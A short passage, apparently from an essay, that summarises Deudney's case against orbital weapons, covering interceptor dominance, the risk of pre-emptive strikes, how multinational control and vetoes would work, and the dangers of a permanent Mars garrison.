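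Deudney describes the argument of some advocates of weapons in orbit, who hope that one country could end war between states by gaining the ability to shoot down anything rising from the ground. The space-based interceptors now planned fall far short of this, and Russia could overwhelm them with its existing missiles. Trying to build such a system would also be extremely dangerous, because rivals who expected to lose their ability to retaliate would have a reason to attack the interceptors while there were still few of them.

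Control by many countries would be less frightening, but they would have to decide who gives the order to fire. If every major power had a veto, the authority could not act against any of them, just as the Security Council could not act against Russia in 2024. Without a veto, each power would have to trust a majority that might turn against it.

Such an authority would have no rival to restrain it, and if its power reached Mars, its subjects could not escape by moving there. A force sent from Earth would arrive months after a war at Mars had started, so the authority would have to keep a permanent garrison there. That garrison would itself be a danger, because its commander would control enough weapons to subdue a planet and any replacement would take months to arrive.
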